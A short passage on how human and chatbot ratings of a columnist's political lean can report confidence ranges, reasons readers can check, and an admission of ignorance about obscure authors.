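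Some human and model ratings already come with part of this information. AllSides gives its reasons for rating Weiss Center and says how confident it is. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* publishes a range instead of a single score when its raters disagree sharply, which happened for 53 of 1,108 party positions. But a range can mislead when the raters disagree about the question itself. If the columnist is near the middle between the parties but clearly to the right of the typical voter, reporting both placements is better than reporting something in between.

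The range should come from tests, because a chatbot can state high confidence when it is wrong. If an audit found that a chatbot placed moderately well-known authors within 1.5 points of the human yardstick nine times out of ten, the chatbot could give a range of 1.5 points either side of its placement of the columnist. The reasons should be evidence readers can check, such as links to particular columns.

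When the chatbot has little information about an author, it should say so and offer to read some of the author's work. For an obscure blogger, "I don't know, but I can read a few posts if you paste them in" is more useful than "centrist".
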